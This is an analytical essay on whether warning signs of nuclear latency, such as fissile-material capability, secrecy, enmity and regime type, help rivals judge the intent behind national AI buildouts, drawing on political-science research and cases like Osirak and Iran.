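# Do the warning signs of nuclear latency apply to national AI buildouts?

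## Nuclear latency, AI buildouts and the problem of reading intent

A country that builds a civilian nuclear industry also builds much of what it would need for a bomb. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a warhead, and plants that reprocess spent fuel recover plutonium that a weapon designer could use. Governments have therefore long studied reactors and enrichment plants abroad and tried to work out what they were for. They looked at who was building them, how openly, what the leaders said and how far the technology had come.

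Artificial intelligence now raises a similar worry. A rival's data centers and AI models may be ordinary commerce or the groundwork for military dominance, and the two can look alike from outside. Whether the nuclear warning signs help to tell them apart depends on what those signs were evidence of.

Worry about nuclear latency is as old as the nuclear industry. *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (Ford, 2024) cites the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its drafters accepted that any country could seize a nuclear plant on its soil and that a token guard could not prevent this. They relied instead on the other countries, which would have their own plants and could respond in kind.

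### Latency, hedging and the threshold

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technology to make fissile material, and so a shorter route to a bomb, but does not have a bomb. Hedging means deliberately keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons without building them. A threshold state could make its first nuclear device within months of deciding to.

Specialists often blur the terms "threshold", "hedging" and "latency", which Levite and Dalton (2026) try to distinguish in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*. They put the threshold at roughly three to six months between a decision to build a weapon and a first explosive device. They treat hedging as a conscious strategy and the threshold as its most advanced form. They reserve "latency" for capabilities that accumulate as an unintended by-product of a peaceful program or another military one, with no plan for a weapon. Sagan (2010),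 in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, instead uses "latency" to mean how quickly a state could build a weapon if it chose to. This definition is better suited to studying rivals because it leaves out motive, and a state usually sees a rival's centrifuges long before it learns why the rival built them.

The three to six months cover more than fissile material. Levite and Dalton list four other things a threshold state has to work on: the design and assembly of a warhead, a missile or aircraft to carry it, military units able to handle and protect it, and a policy for holding the option in reserve. Analysts still tend to watch the fissile material because it is the bottleneck outsiders can most easily see and count. The usual measure is breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough fissile material for one weapon.

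Levite and Dalton compare the path to nuclear weapons to a mountain climb. On the lower slopes, day hikers mix with people who mean to reach the summit, and observers can't tell them apart. Further up, the climbers carry ropes and ice axes, which people bring only deliberately. A threshold state has reached a camp just below the peak. It can stay there for years, though staying has drawbacks and others try to push it up or down.

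The comparison is helpful up to a point. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state partly by its intentions, alongside its technical program. They say Japan has had much of the necessary technology since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, yet there is little public evidence that it plans to. Japan would therefore count as a threshold state if judged by how quickly it could build a weapon, but as latent if judged by intention. To classify a country, an analyst must already know its intentions, which are what a worried neighbor is trying to find out.

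### What a rival has to estimate

A rival has to estimate both what the other state could do and what it intends to do. The bomb will come as a surprise if the rival underestimates either, while overestimating them can cause enough alarm to start a crisis.

States can arm against each other even when none of them wants a fight. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. One state strengthens itself for protection, and others arm in response because they cannot be sure of its purpose. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), attributed the dilemma to the absence of any authority above states, which hampers even those content with the status quo. The dilemma is worst where attack has the advantage over defense and outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. For a technology with civilian uses, the corresponding property is distinguishability,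 meaning how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones.

In the political scientist Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, a state looks threatening according to its overall power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, compared this theory with the older idea that states join forces against the strongest, and found that it better explained the alliance choices of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Power alone also fails to explain the alliances of the early Cold War. In 1950, on Walt's figures, the United States produced about 40 percent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, and the United States also led in deliverable atomic weapons. Yet the richer and larger coalition formed on the American side. Walt adds that, of two equally strong states, the one that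 seems more aggressive will provoke more opposition.

Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, applies much the same reasoning to nuclear technology. Hardly anyone minds that Germany belongs to Urenco, a uranium enrichment consortium, and Ford thinks this is proper. Iran's enrichment, by contrast, worries many people. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of intention, because Ford also judges Iran to be much closer to a weapon, so both capability and conduct make Iran more worrying than Germany.

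Intent is harder to estimate. According to Levite and Dalton, a country's leaders may be divided, change their aims as the program advances or meets resistance, and deceive their own public as well as foreigners. Experts from established nuclear powers also tend to assume that a newcomer will be as careful about testing and reliability as their own laboratories were decades ago. Even insiders can be wrong, as when Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein progress that was not technically feasible. By the time of the Biden administration, Iran was so close to a weapon that American intelligence assessments of the threat's gravity depended mainly on judgments about its leaders' intentions.

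Sometimes a government has no settled intention for outsiders to discover. Sagan, drawing on Itty Abraham's work, distinguishes nuclear ambiguity, where outsiders do not know what a government has decided, from nuclear ambivalence, where the government itself is undecided. Better intelligence can resolve ambiguity, but in a case of ambivalence even perfect intelligence would show only that the government has not decided.

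### What an AI buildout consists of

An AI buildout is the stock of chips, data centers, power supply, staff and models that a country's firms and government accumulate. The chips are processors suited to doing vast numbers of simple calculations at once. Data centers hold thousands of them and use electricity on an industrial scale. Engineers use this equipment for training runs, which are long computations that make a model from data, and then to run the finished model for users. Compute is the computing power used for either purpose, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time.

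Almost everything in this list has both civilian and military uses. The processors that run a bank's customer service software can also be used to sort satellite photographs, and a model that repairs commercial software can be used to find weak points in an enemy's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work), describe two routes from civilian to military use. Armed forces can use a general system directly, for instance in intelligence work, or the general system can speed up progress in narrower military AI. They worry that one result could be intelligence gathering good enough to locate nuclear warheads, missiles and submarines. A country that could no longer hide these would lose confidence that it could strike back after an attack.

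Other writers stress speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the concern that a small lead in AI may help its owner build the next, better system sooner, so the balance between states could shift quickly. On that view, a rival has reason to worry about a commercial lead well before anyone puts it to military use.

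Less separates civilian from military use in AI than in nuclear power, and this matters for every indicator. A country with a civilian enrichment plant must still enrich the material further, convert it to metal and build a warhead, among other steps, before it has a bomb. Turning a commercial model into a military one may take little more than a contract and some adaptation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites American military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as a sign of official interest in buying such capabilities. The awards are evidence of demand, but much weaker evidence of a plan to subdue anyone, since armed forces buy most kinds of useful software.

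A rival watching an AI buildout must also estimate a third thing, which is what winning the AI race would bring. After 1945 everyone knew that a nuclear weapon was possible and roughly what it would do, but the outcome of an AI race is far less certain. Some analysts expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every domain and to keep that power indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it quite unclear whether AI could ever confer one. They observe that an adversary of the United States may doubt three separate things: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Only the last two doubts have close nuclear equivalents. The first ought to dampen alarm, although they warn that fear could grow with AI progress even while the technical question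 stays open.

Walt's four parts also need some adjustment for AI. Power still applies readily, in the form of chips, money and skilled people. Proximity probably matters less, because a cyberattack does not weaken with distance. Offensive capability is hard to separate from general capability, for the reasons just given. Threat assessments therefore depend more on perceived intentions, the part outsiders are worst at judging.

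### Nuclear lessons for AI in earlier research

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history or theory for lessons about governing AI. The works, found by searching academic databases and the web, fall into four problem areas.

One group of works covers the early years of a transformative technology, including physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret before 1945. Another covers international security and strategy, including the proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that states could deter one another from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. The third group contains works on international institutions and agreements, many of them about whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the inspections and accounting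 known as safeguards. The fourth covers domestic safety regulation, with nuclear regulators and liability law for nuclear accidents as models.

Critics of the analogy point out that AI, unlike the bomb, is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private firms lead the work, and that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz grants these differences but argues that they weaken the analogy less than critics suppose, because much of the literature never relied on a close likeness between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear strategy supplies a vocabulary for describing competition, including the ways AI competition differs. Nuclear history also offers warnings about policies that failed or would fail for AI. The radical plans of the 1940s make bold proposals easier to discuss today.

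The defense works for those purposes, but not for warning signs. The claim that secrecy, or a certain level of technical progress, marks a dangerous AI program as it marked a dangerous nuclear one does depend on likeness, because the sign has to work the same way in both cases. Hatz's point about warnings still holds. If a trusted nuclear sign fails for AI, any government inclined to rely on it would benefit from knowing that.

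Hatz's account of the 43 works describes no test of how rivals interpret each other's programs, though two of the works come close. Hickey's 2024 study draws the lesson from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that engineers should make civilian and military AI easier to tell apart. Baker's 2023 study of arms control verification concludes that checks on AI could become manageable if they centered on chips. Both are about what states could confirm under an agreement, which is a different problem from judging a rival's program without one. A third work, by Boudreaux and colleagues, deals with perception, but of a proposal rather than a building program. It concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

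The gap may be partly due to how Hatz selected works. Hatz excluded those that make no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, so a purely diagnostic study would not have qualified. More recent writing also has aims other than diagnosis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly but keeps the nuclear one, in part because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. Shared intuitions make an argument easier to follow, but they don't show that any particular warning sign is reliable.

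### When a warning sign carries over

A nuclear indicator applies to AI if it predicted alarm among rivals in nuclear cases, if it has an AI counterpart that outsiders can observe, and if that counterpart appears more often in threatening programs than in harmless ones. Here, a program is threatening if its owner is seeking a weapon or, in AI, a capability it would use to coerce or disarm a rival.

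Either the first or the third condition can hold without the other, because observers can misjudge how dangerous a program is. Sagan recounts that after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated. But before the invasion of 2003, the United States was alarmed by a nuclear program that Iraq no longer had.

The second condition can be met with poor indicators. Sagan describes how political scientists measured nuclear capability with whatever national statistics they could find. They used car, radio and television manufacturing as a proxy for expertise in explosives and electronics, and three years of running a research reactor as a proxy for nuclear engineers. One such data set rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Its compilers had left out the supply of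 fissile material, which every nuclear weapon requires. Anyone who counts data centers or AI patents because they are easy to count risks the same mistake.

The third condition is a matter of probability, and a short formula states it:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that a program is threatening before seeing the sign. The likelihood ratio is the share of threatening programs that show the sign, divided by the share of harmless programs that show it. Their product is the odds that the program is threatening after seeing the sign. A likelihood ratio well above 1 should raise suspicion, a ratio near 1 should barely change it, and a ratio below 1 should lower it.

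According to Levite and Dalton, some thirty states explored nuclear weapons or a threshold capability between the 1950s and the 1980s, and five of them, counting Israel, are believed to have ended up with weapons. From that record, the prior odds that a program leads to weapons are about 1 to 5, a probability of 17 percent. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80 percent of the programs that led to weapons and 20 percent of the others. Its likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing it raises the odds to 4 to 5 and the probability to 44 percent. If the sign appears in 60 percent of the others, the ratio drops to 1.33 and the probability rises to only 21 percent. The percentages for the sign are invented, but they show how quickly a sign loses its value when it is also common in programs that did not lead to weapons.

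Real figures can be just as unhelpful. In 1977 Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues sorted countries without nuclear weapons by how close they were to a bomb, and Sagan reprints the lists. Nine had full access to fissile material. Fifteen more had a reactor but no fissile material outside the reactor and its spent fuel. A rough count of those that built weapons, including Israel, is now possible.

| Position in 1977 | Built weapons | Did not |
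|---|---|---|
| Access to fissile material | 1 (South Africa) | 8 |
| Reactor only | 2 (Israel, Pakistan) | 13 |

One of the three builders had access to fissile material, against 8 of the 21 other countries. The likelihood ratio is 0.88, so access was, if anything, very slight evidence that a country was not building a bomb. According to leaked American intelligence from 1970, however, Israel had enough plutonium for a weapon, and counting it as having access doubles the ratio to 1.75. With only three builders in the sample, neither number is reliable. Still, most of the countries that could have built a bomb fastest were countries like Canada, Belgium and Sweden, and their capability showed how quickly they could build one far more than whether they intended to.

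Levite and Dalton hold that no single indicator is reliable and recommend reading each one as part of a pattern. An analyst may multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent within each kind of program, and often they are not. For example, military involvement tends to bring secrecy, so giving both signs full weight counts some of the same evidence twice.

There is no table for AI like the one for 1977, because no buildout has yet finished and made its purpose clear. The top half of the ratio, the share of threatening programs that show a sign, is therefore unknown. The bottom half, the share of harmless programs that show it, is easier to estimate, using buildouts that almost everyone regards as commercial. Since the top half cannot exceed 100 percent, the ratio is at most 1 divided by the bottom half. If four in five ordinary commercial buildouts show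 the sign, the ratio is at most 1.25.

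## What the record shows about when latent nuclear programs alarmed rivals

For now, the only evidence about what alarms a rival comes from nuclear programs. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count 32 states that at some time had a working plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium. Ten of them built nuclear weapons, 17 had a weapons program but never got a bomb, and five had only energy programs (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain). A rival that assumed all 32 had weapons programs would have been right about 27 of them, though sometimes at the wrong date. If it assumed they would all get a bomb, it would have been right about ten.

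Even these counts depend on judgments about intent. Whitlark and Mehta treat Spain's nuclear program as purely civilian. But in *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) cites a 1987 report in the newspaper *El País* that Spanish officials saw their capacity to build a bomb as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa.

### Disputes, sanctions and overtures

Political scientists who study latency often work from a list of 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants that governments built in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. The list records each plant's size, whether it had a military purpose, whether work on it began in secret and whether it was under safeguards.

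The compilers first used the list to test whether latency attracts or discourages attack. They recorded whether one country started a militarized dispute with another, meaning it threatened, displayed or used force, for every pair of countries in every year from 1945 to 2000. A country counted as latent if it had at least one working plant and no nuclear weapons. Latency lowered the chance of becoming a target by nearly 40 percent when the other factors in their model were held at average values. An active effort to build a bomb had no clear effect on how often others started disputes.

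The second finding is odd if disputes are a sign of alarm, since a country racing to build a bomb should alarm its neighbors more than the Netherlands does. But disputes may be a poor measure of alarm, because a neighbor too afraid to start one looks the same in these data as a neighbor with no worries.

The protective effect is also in doubt. Mehta and Whitlark concluded in 2017 that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Using a different research design and counting only violent disputes, they found no sign that latency deterred attackers. Latent states were more likely to face American economic sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

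Sanctions are a somewhat better guide to alarm than disputes, because a government has to decide that a program deserves a penalty. But these were American sanctions, and the United States has opposed the spread of enrichment and reprocessing to friends as well as enemies. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted Seoul to understand that the whole security relationship was at stake, even though the United States did not fear a South Korean attack.

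A rival's alarm would be more justified if latent states started more disputes. The compilers of the plant list initially found that latent states were 77 percent more likely to start one, but the effect lost statistical significance once they accounted for active weapons programs. Later work on the same period found a more durable effect. Latency raised the yearly chance that one country would start a dispute with a given other country from about 0.00015 to 0.00021, a 40 percent increase, or six extra disputes a year for every 100,000 pairs of countries. The effect was concentrated in personalist dictatorships, where one ruler faces few checks from a party, army or legislature. For most latent states, then, the plants by themselves gave a neighbor little extra reason to expect a dispute.

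Rivals also look at the character of a country's leader. A statistical analysis published in 2023 tested whether this helps predict disputes, using yearly data on countries from 1945 to 2004 and a score for each leader's hawkishness based on background, ideology and psychological traits. Among countries without latency, hawks were more likely than doves to start disputes, although the difference was statistically significant only by the looser of the usual standards. The researchers had expected latency to embolden hawks more than doves, but they found no detectable difference between the two among latent countries. Latency was associated with more disputes under both kinds of leader. The estimates for latent states were very uncertain, so the analysis could have missed a real difference, but the result still gives rivals less reason to relax when a dove takes office in a latent state or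 to panic when a hawk does. Neither latency nor the type of leader had a significant effect on how often a country became a target of disputes.

Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, measured American offers of cooperation using event data, which are records of individual interactions between governments. States with openly acknowledged laboratory-scale plants, the smallest kind, received more offers. States that made a concerted effort to hide their plants received fewer, whether these were laboratory plants or the more advanced pilot plants.

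Mattiacci and colleagues suggest that the United States may use cooperation to keep a latent state from moving closer to a weapon. Whitlark and Mehta give the example of Japan, which received significant American military and economic assistance after 1972 while running an open civilian program. If this explanation is right, such assistance can come from worry about a program, so it doesn't necessarily show that openness reassured the United States.

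The result for hidden plants is harder to interpret. The United States cannot respond to a plant it does not know about, and scholars classify plants as secret with hindsight. American agencies did sometimes know early. They had watched Iran's enrichment plant near Qom for three years before it became public in 2009. But the drop in overtures may also mean only that governments that hide nuclear plants tend to be on bad terms with the United States already.

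### Whether latency deters or provokes

These mixed results add to a long-running dispute. Some argue that latency is a virtual deterrent, because an attacker must consider that the victim could respond by building a bomb. Others argue that an unfinished capability provokes attack, because it gives a rival both a reason to strike and time to do it.

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the theoretical chapter of Fuhrmann's book, sets out three ways deterrence without weapons might work. A state can threaten to arm itself if others attack it. It can threaten to build a bomb during the war and use it. Or it can get so close to a bomb that nobody is sure it does not have one. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, made the first kind of threat almost explicitly when he said that the decision to start producing a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

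Skeptics point to the time it takes to build a bomb. An attacker may expect to win before the victim can finish one; Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in 1939 in little more than a month. Leaders also tend to discount a penalty that will arrive years later, perhaps under a successor. Michael Quinlan, a former British defense official, thought it imprudent to rely on every potential attacker being wise and far-sighted enough for this kind of deterrence to work. The threat is also hard to carry out, since a country that builds a bomb risks sanctions and the loss of friends. And a state that advertises how quickly it could arm may convince a rival to strike first.

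Fuhrmann argues that rivals' reactions depend on whether the latent state shows restraint by persuading others that it won't build weapons unless someone attacks or seriously threatens it. He compared how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations before and after one of them acquired enrichment or reprocessing capability, using data from 1946 to 2010. When the new latent state showed restraint, the rivals' positions moved 8 to 12 percent closer over at least the next six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they moved 10 to 32 percent further apart.

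This bears directly on warning signs, because rivals reacted in opposite ways to two groups with the same kind of technology. But a state may change its votes for reasons unrelated to fear, and may vote alongside a neighbor it distrusts. Fuhrmann also concedes a more basic weakness, which is that the data record what the latent state was doing, while the theory depends on what its rivals believed. Different countries judged the same program differently, and so did officials within one country: some Israelis did not share Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's view of Iran's intentions. For this reason, Fuhrmann relied more on case studies than on statistics. Survey experiments measure perception more directly by asking people how threatening they find a described program, but the respondents are rarely the people who decide on war.

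Fuhrmann compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. If both had raced to build a bomb, they would have finished at about the same time, and Belgium might have finished first. Yet other governments worried about Argentina, and there is no indication that they worried about Belgium. Fuhrmann attributes the difference to Argentina having an active program to produce fissile material, whereas Belgium's reprocessing plant had stopped operating in 1974.

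Argentina and Belgium also differed in other ways, since Argentina had a military government until 1983 and fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Belgium's own history is better evidence because its alliance and form of government stayed the same. In 1958, when Belgium was preparing to host the plant, the CIA took the possibility of a Belgian bomb seriously enough to write about it. That worry apparently disappeared after the plant closed, even though the know-how remained.

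### Volpe's middle range

Latent states have also used their nuclear programs to demand concessions from the United States, a practice Volpe (2017) studied in *Atomic Leverage*. Japan threatened to keep its civil nuclear program free of restrictions as it pressed for the return of Okinawa, and Italy did the same to get more military assistance. In the early 1990s, North Korea threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless it received energy aid.

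A state that bargains this way has to convince the United States both that it will move toward a bomb if the United States refuses and that it will stop if the United States agrees. The threat is not credible if the program is primitive, but if the program is very advanced, the promise to stop is hard to believe and burdensome to prove. Volpe argues that leverage is greatest in between, and that this "sweet spot" consistently corresponds to the ability to produce fissile material. Volpe supports this argument with case studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea.

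Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree about whether a very capable state can still prove that it means no harm. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that influence generally grows as a state gets closer to a bomb, provided that it shows restraint. On this view, a state that can already make fissile material can still reassure others, for example by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and complying with it, or by avoiding work on explosives and test sites. Volpe accepts that agreements can signal restraint but thinks a convincing signal eventually requires too much of the state.

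If Volpe is right, leverage is a poor measure of alarm when a program is so frightening that no bargain seems safe. The case studies are also limited because the United States was the target each time, and two of the three challengers were its allies. American officials who worried about a Japanese or South Korean bomb feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and perhaps being drawn into a war. A neighbor could also fear that the bomb would be used against it.

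### Programs that rivals attacked or planned to attack

Plans for an attack are more direct evidence of alarm than votes or sanctions. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. This was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged.

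Including attacks that were considered but never carried out is a strength of the design, because a frightened government may hold back for practical reasons. But by Fuhrmann's count, states seriously considered a preventive attack on nuclear plants in only 18 cases from 1942 to 2000. The model's coefficient for earlier violence was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the effect is fairly clearly positive but its size is uncertain. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but adds no new cases.

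Whether a government attacks a rival's nuclear program also depends on the international condemnation and military consequences it expects. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but abandoned it at the last minute, partly because officials feared international condemnation. The Kennedy administration considered both sabotage and tactical nuclear weapons against China's program. American officials judged that the military consequences of attacking China would be too severe, and later reached the same conclusion about North Korea.

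These accounts are hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical finding that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of condemnation seemed to deter states. Those risks may matter mostly at the last step, for governments already alarmed enough to have a plan. With so few cases, a statistical model could easily fail to detect that.

A latent nuclear program can alarm a rival even when the two countries have never fought a war. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test. It considered attacking and asked the United States for help, but the United States did not give it. The Soviet Union and South Africa had no history of direct war, but a test site is much harder than a reactor to explain as part of an energy program.

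### Osirak, Al Kibar and Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful purposes and that was under IAEA safeguards. Neither fact reassured Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, who said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and another Holocaust would have followed. Begin was both forecasting Iraq's capability and judging Saddam's character. Iraq had also fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. The head of the IAEA criticized the raid, and many others saw it as an indictment of the whole safeguards system.

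In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at Al Kibar in Syria that North Korea was helping to build. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be militarily simple but declined, expecting "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. The same reactor was a more urgent threat to Israel, which had fought Syria in 1967 and 1973 and lay within easy reach of it, than to the United States. Israel first publicly admitted the raid in 2018, when its military chief said that the country would not accept capabilities that threatened its existence.

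Neither reactor was operating when Israel struck. Bombing a working reactor can spread radioactive material, so an attacker has a reason to strike before the reactor starts up. Each country also had a single main facility to hit. The date of a strike may therefore reflect when the chance to attack was closing more than when fear was greatest.

Iran was a harder target, with many sites, some once hidden and some underground. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, noted that Iran, as an autocracy, fit the profile of a country that others would talk about attacking. They thought an attack was less likely than the news coverage implied. Since 1941 there had been only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities, both by Israel against countries it had already fought in several wars, and neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with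 Iran. They also doubted that bombing would achieve much.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, the United States joined later that month, and both attacked Iran again in 2026. The missing condition had been met by 2025, because Iran and Israel struck each other's territory directly in 2024. That sequence fits the 2010 findings. But the 2024 fighting also weakened Iran's air defenses, which made an attack easier, so the sequence does not show that the fighting made Israel more afraid of an Iranian bomb.

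On the first day of Israel's 2025 campaign, Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. Iran's stockpile had been growing for years, so the new part of the public case was the claim about those steps. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israeli officials called the attack preemptive, which means striking an enemy who is about to strike. doc.surf's *Preventive war* classes it as preventive, because the aim was to stop a more distant danger.

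The attacks are a problem for the idea that advanced latency protects its owner. Fuhrmann had argued that a state with working enrichment plants is a less attractive target because its facilities are scattered and its scientists can rebuild. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026) again lists what latent deterrence needs to succeed: the means to make fissile material, high stakes, and the ability to convince others that the state is not bent on arming. Fuhrmann thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan meet these conditions best. Iran plainly failed to convince Israel. But the theory could become impossible to refute if analysts treat an attack as proof that the state failed to reassure its rivals. To test the theory, they would need to judge how reassuring a program is before knowing what its rivals did.

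### Warning signs that occur together

Most programs that alarmed a rival enough for it to plan an attack had several warning signs at once. The cases below are among the best known, and they include one program, Algeria's, that a hostile state left alone.

| Program | Rival | Earlier war between them | Government | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Yes | Autocracy | Bombed it |
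| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Yes | Autocracy | Bombed it |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | Yes | Autocracy | Approved an attack, then called it off |
| China, early 1960s | United States | Yes | Autocracy | Considered an attack |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Yes | Autocracy | Considered an attack |
| Israel, 1967 | Egypt | Yes | Democracy | Planned an attack |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | No | White minority rule | Considered an attack |
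| Algeria, 1990s | Israel | No | Autocracy | Left it alone |

The first five programs all belonged to autocracies that had fought the rival, so only the other three help show whether autocracy or the past war mattered. Egypt's plan to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona suggests that a past war can be enough to alarm a rival without autocracy. Algeria's case suggests that autocracy is not enough without a major war, although Israel may also have thought Algeria's program less advanced. South Africa's case shows that a rival can consider an attack without an earlier war when it sees signs of a test. A single new case could change any of these conclusions.

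Other signs overlap in the same way. Personalist dictatorships have about a 10 percent chance of pursuing latency in a given year, compared with about 5 percent for other governments, so the type of government and the technology are linked before any rival reacts. Secrecy is even harder to separate from other signs. Of the 31 countries on the list of plants, 21 built at least one in secret, and all 21 arguably had a dedicated weapons program. To find out how much alarm secrecy causes by itself, researchers would need secret plants in countries that were not seeking a bomb, and the list may not contain any.

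## Enmity and alliance: who is building

A government usually has an opinion of a foreign country before it examines that country's enrichment plant. That opinion is based on past wars, current disputes, alliances and a sense of being on the same side. It gives the government a prior estimate of the danger, which later warning signs raise or lower.

A government's prior belief about a builder can affect its conclusion more than a warning sign does. Suppose two governments see the same program show a sign that is four times as common in threatening programs as in harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. The first government is friendly with the builder and starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the program threatens it. The sign raises those odds to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4 percent. The second is an enemy of the builder and starts at even odds, so the same sign makes it 80 percent sure,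 and both have reasoned correctly. To reach even odds from a single sign, the friendly government would need one that is 99 times as common in threatening programs as in harmless ones.

### Friendship as a starting estimate

In the best-known illustration, Wendt (1995) argues in *Constructing International Politics* that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not. The five weapons were hypothetical, since North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006. Wendt is a constructivist, a scholar who holds that shared ideas shape world politics along with material power. On this view, what a country's weapons mean to another country depends on what the two have come to expect of each other.

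Wendt was arguing against neorealists, who explain world politics mainly by how power is distributed among states. He wrote that they would probably agree about the British weapons, but that their theory can't explain why friendship matters. Walt's balance-of-threat theory can, because it treats perceived intentions as part of a threat. A neorealist could also reply that Britain and the United States became friends because they faced the same enemies, so power explains the friendship too. Whatever its cause, the friendship lowers the odds of a threat, so the dispute makes little difference to a government judging a program today.

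Wendt argued that states create their relationships by how they treat each other. In his account, arming can set off a security dilemma, while reassurance, like the Soviet Union's in the late 1980s, can build trust. Prior odds can therefore go out of date. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and negotiated to sell it power reactors. American officials worried even then about what the shah might do with plutonium, but they treated the program as something to manage and profit from. After the 1979 revolution, they treated a much smaller program as a danger. Iran's government and leader had also changed, so the case does not isolate the effect of enmity, but the technology clearly did not cause the change in how American officials treated the program.

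Enmity clearly predicts alarm. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a history of violent conflict made attacks on nuclear programs more likely. It is less clear whether enmity also predicts dangerous programs. A country with dangerous enemies has a stronger reason to want a bomb, and the bomb would probably be meant for those enemies. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all had such enemies when they built their bombs. South Korea, Taiwan and Egypt also had such enemies but did not build one.

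Enmity is a relationship between two countries, so it is the same for everything one of them builds. A data center for Chinese hospitals and one for the Chinese armed forces both belong to a rival of the United States. The fact that a rival is building them therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot help an analyst tell the two apart. It also cannot show when a program has changed course. An analyst who has already included enmity in the prior odds should not count it again by reading each new fact in the most hostile way, though this is hard to avoid in practice.

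### Experiments that change the builder

Countries differ in too many ways for history to show how much the builder's identity matters by itself. Survey experiments avoid this problem by describing the same program to every respondent and randomly varying facts about the country building it.

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran a survey experiment with roughly 760 British and 1,270 American adults. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support a military strike to stop it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Support for a strike was about 34 percent against the autocracy and 21 percent against the democracy in Britain, and about 53 and 42 percent in the United States. The weapons program was the same in both versions, so the gaps of 13 and 11 percentage points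 came from what respondents believed about the country developing it.

Tomz and Weeks also examined why respondents were less willing to strike a democracy. Respondents found the democracy less threatening and thought it more wrong to attack one, while their expectations of losses or failure explained little of the difference. Support for a strike is therefore an imperfect measure of alarm, because people may fear a program and still think it immoral to bomb it.

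A shared political system also reassures people less when they see the other country as a rival. *Public Opinion, Rivalry, and the Democratic Peace* (Kim, Kim and Kwak, 2024) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of South Koreans. Participants were less willing to strike democracies than autocracies, but much of this reluctance disappeared if the democracy was a rival.

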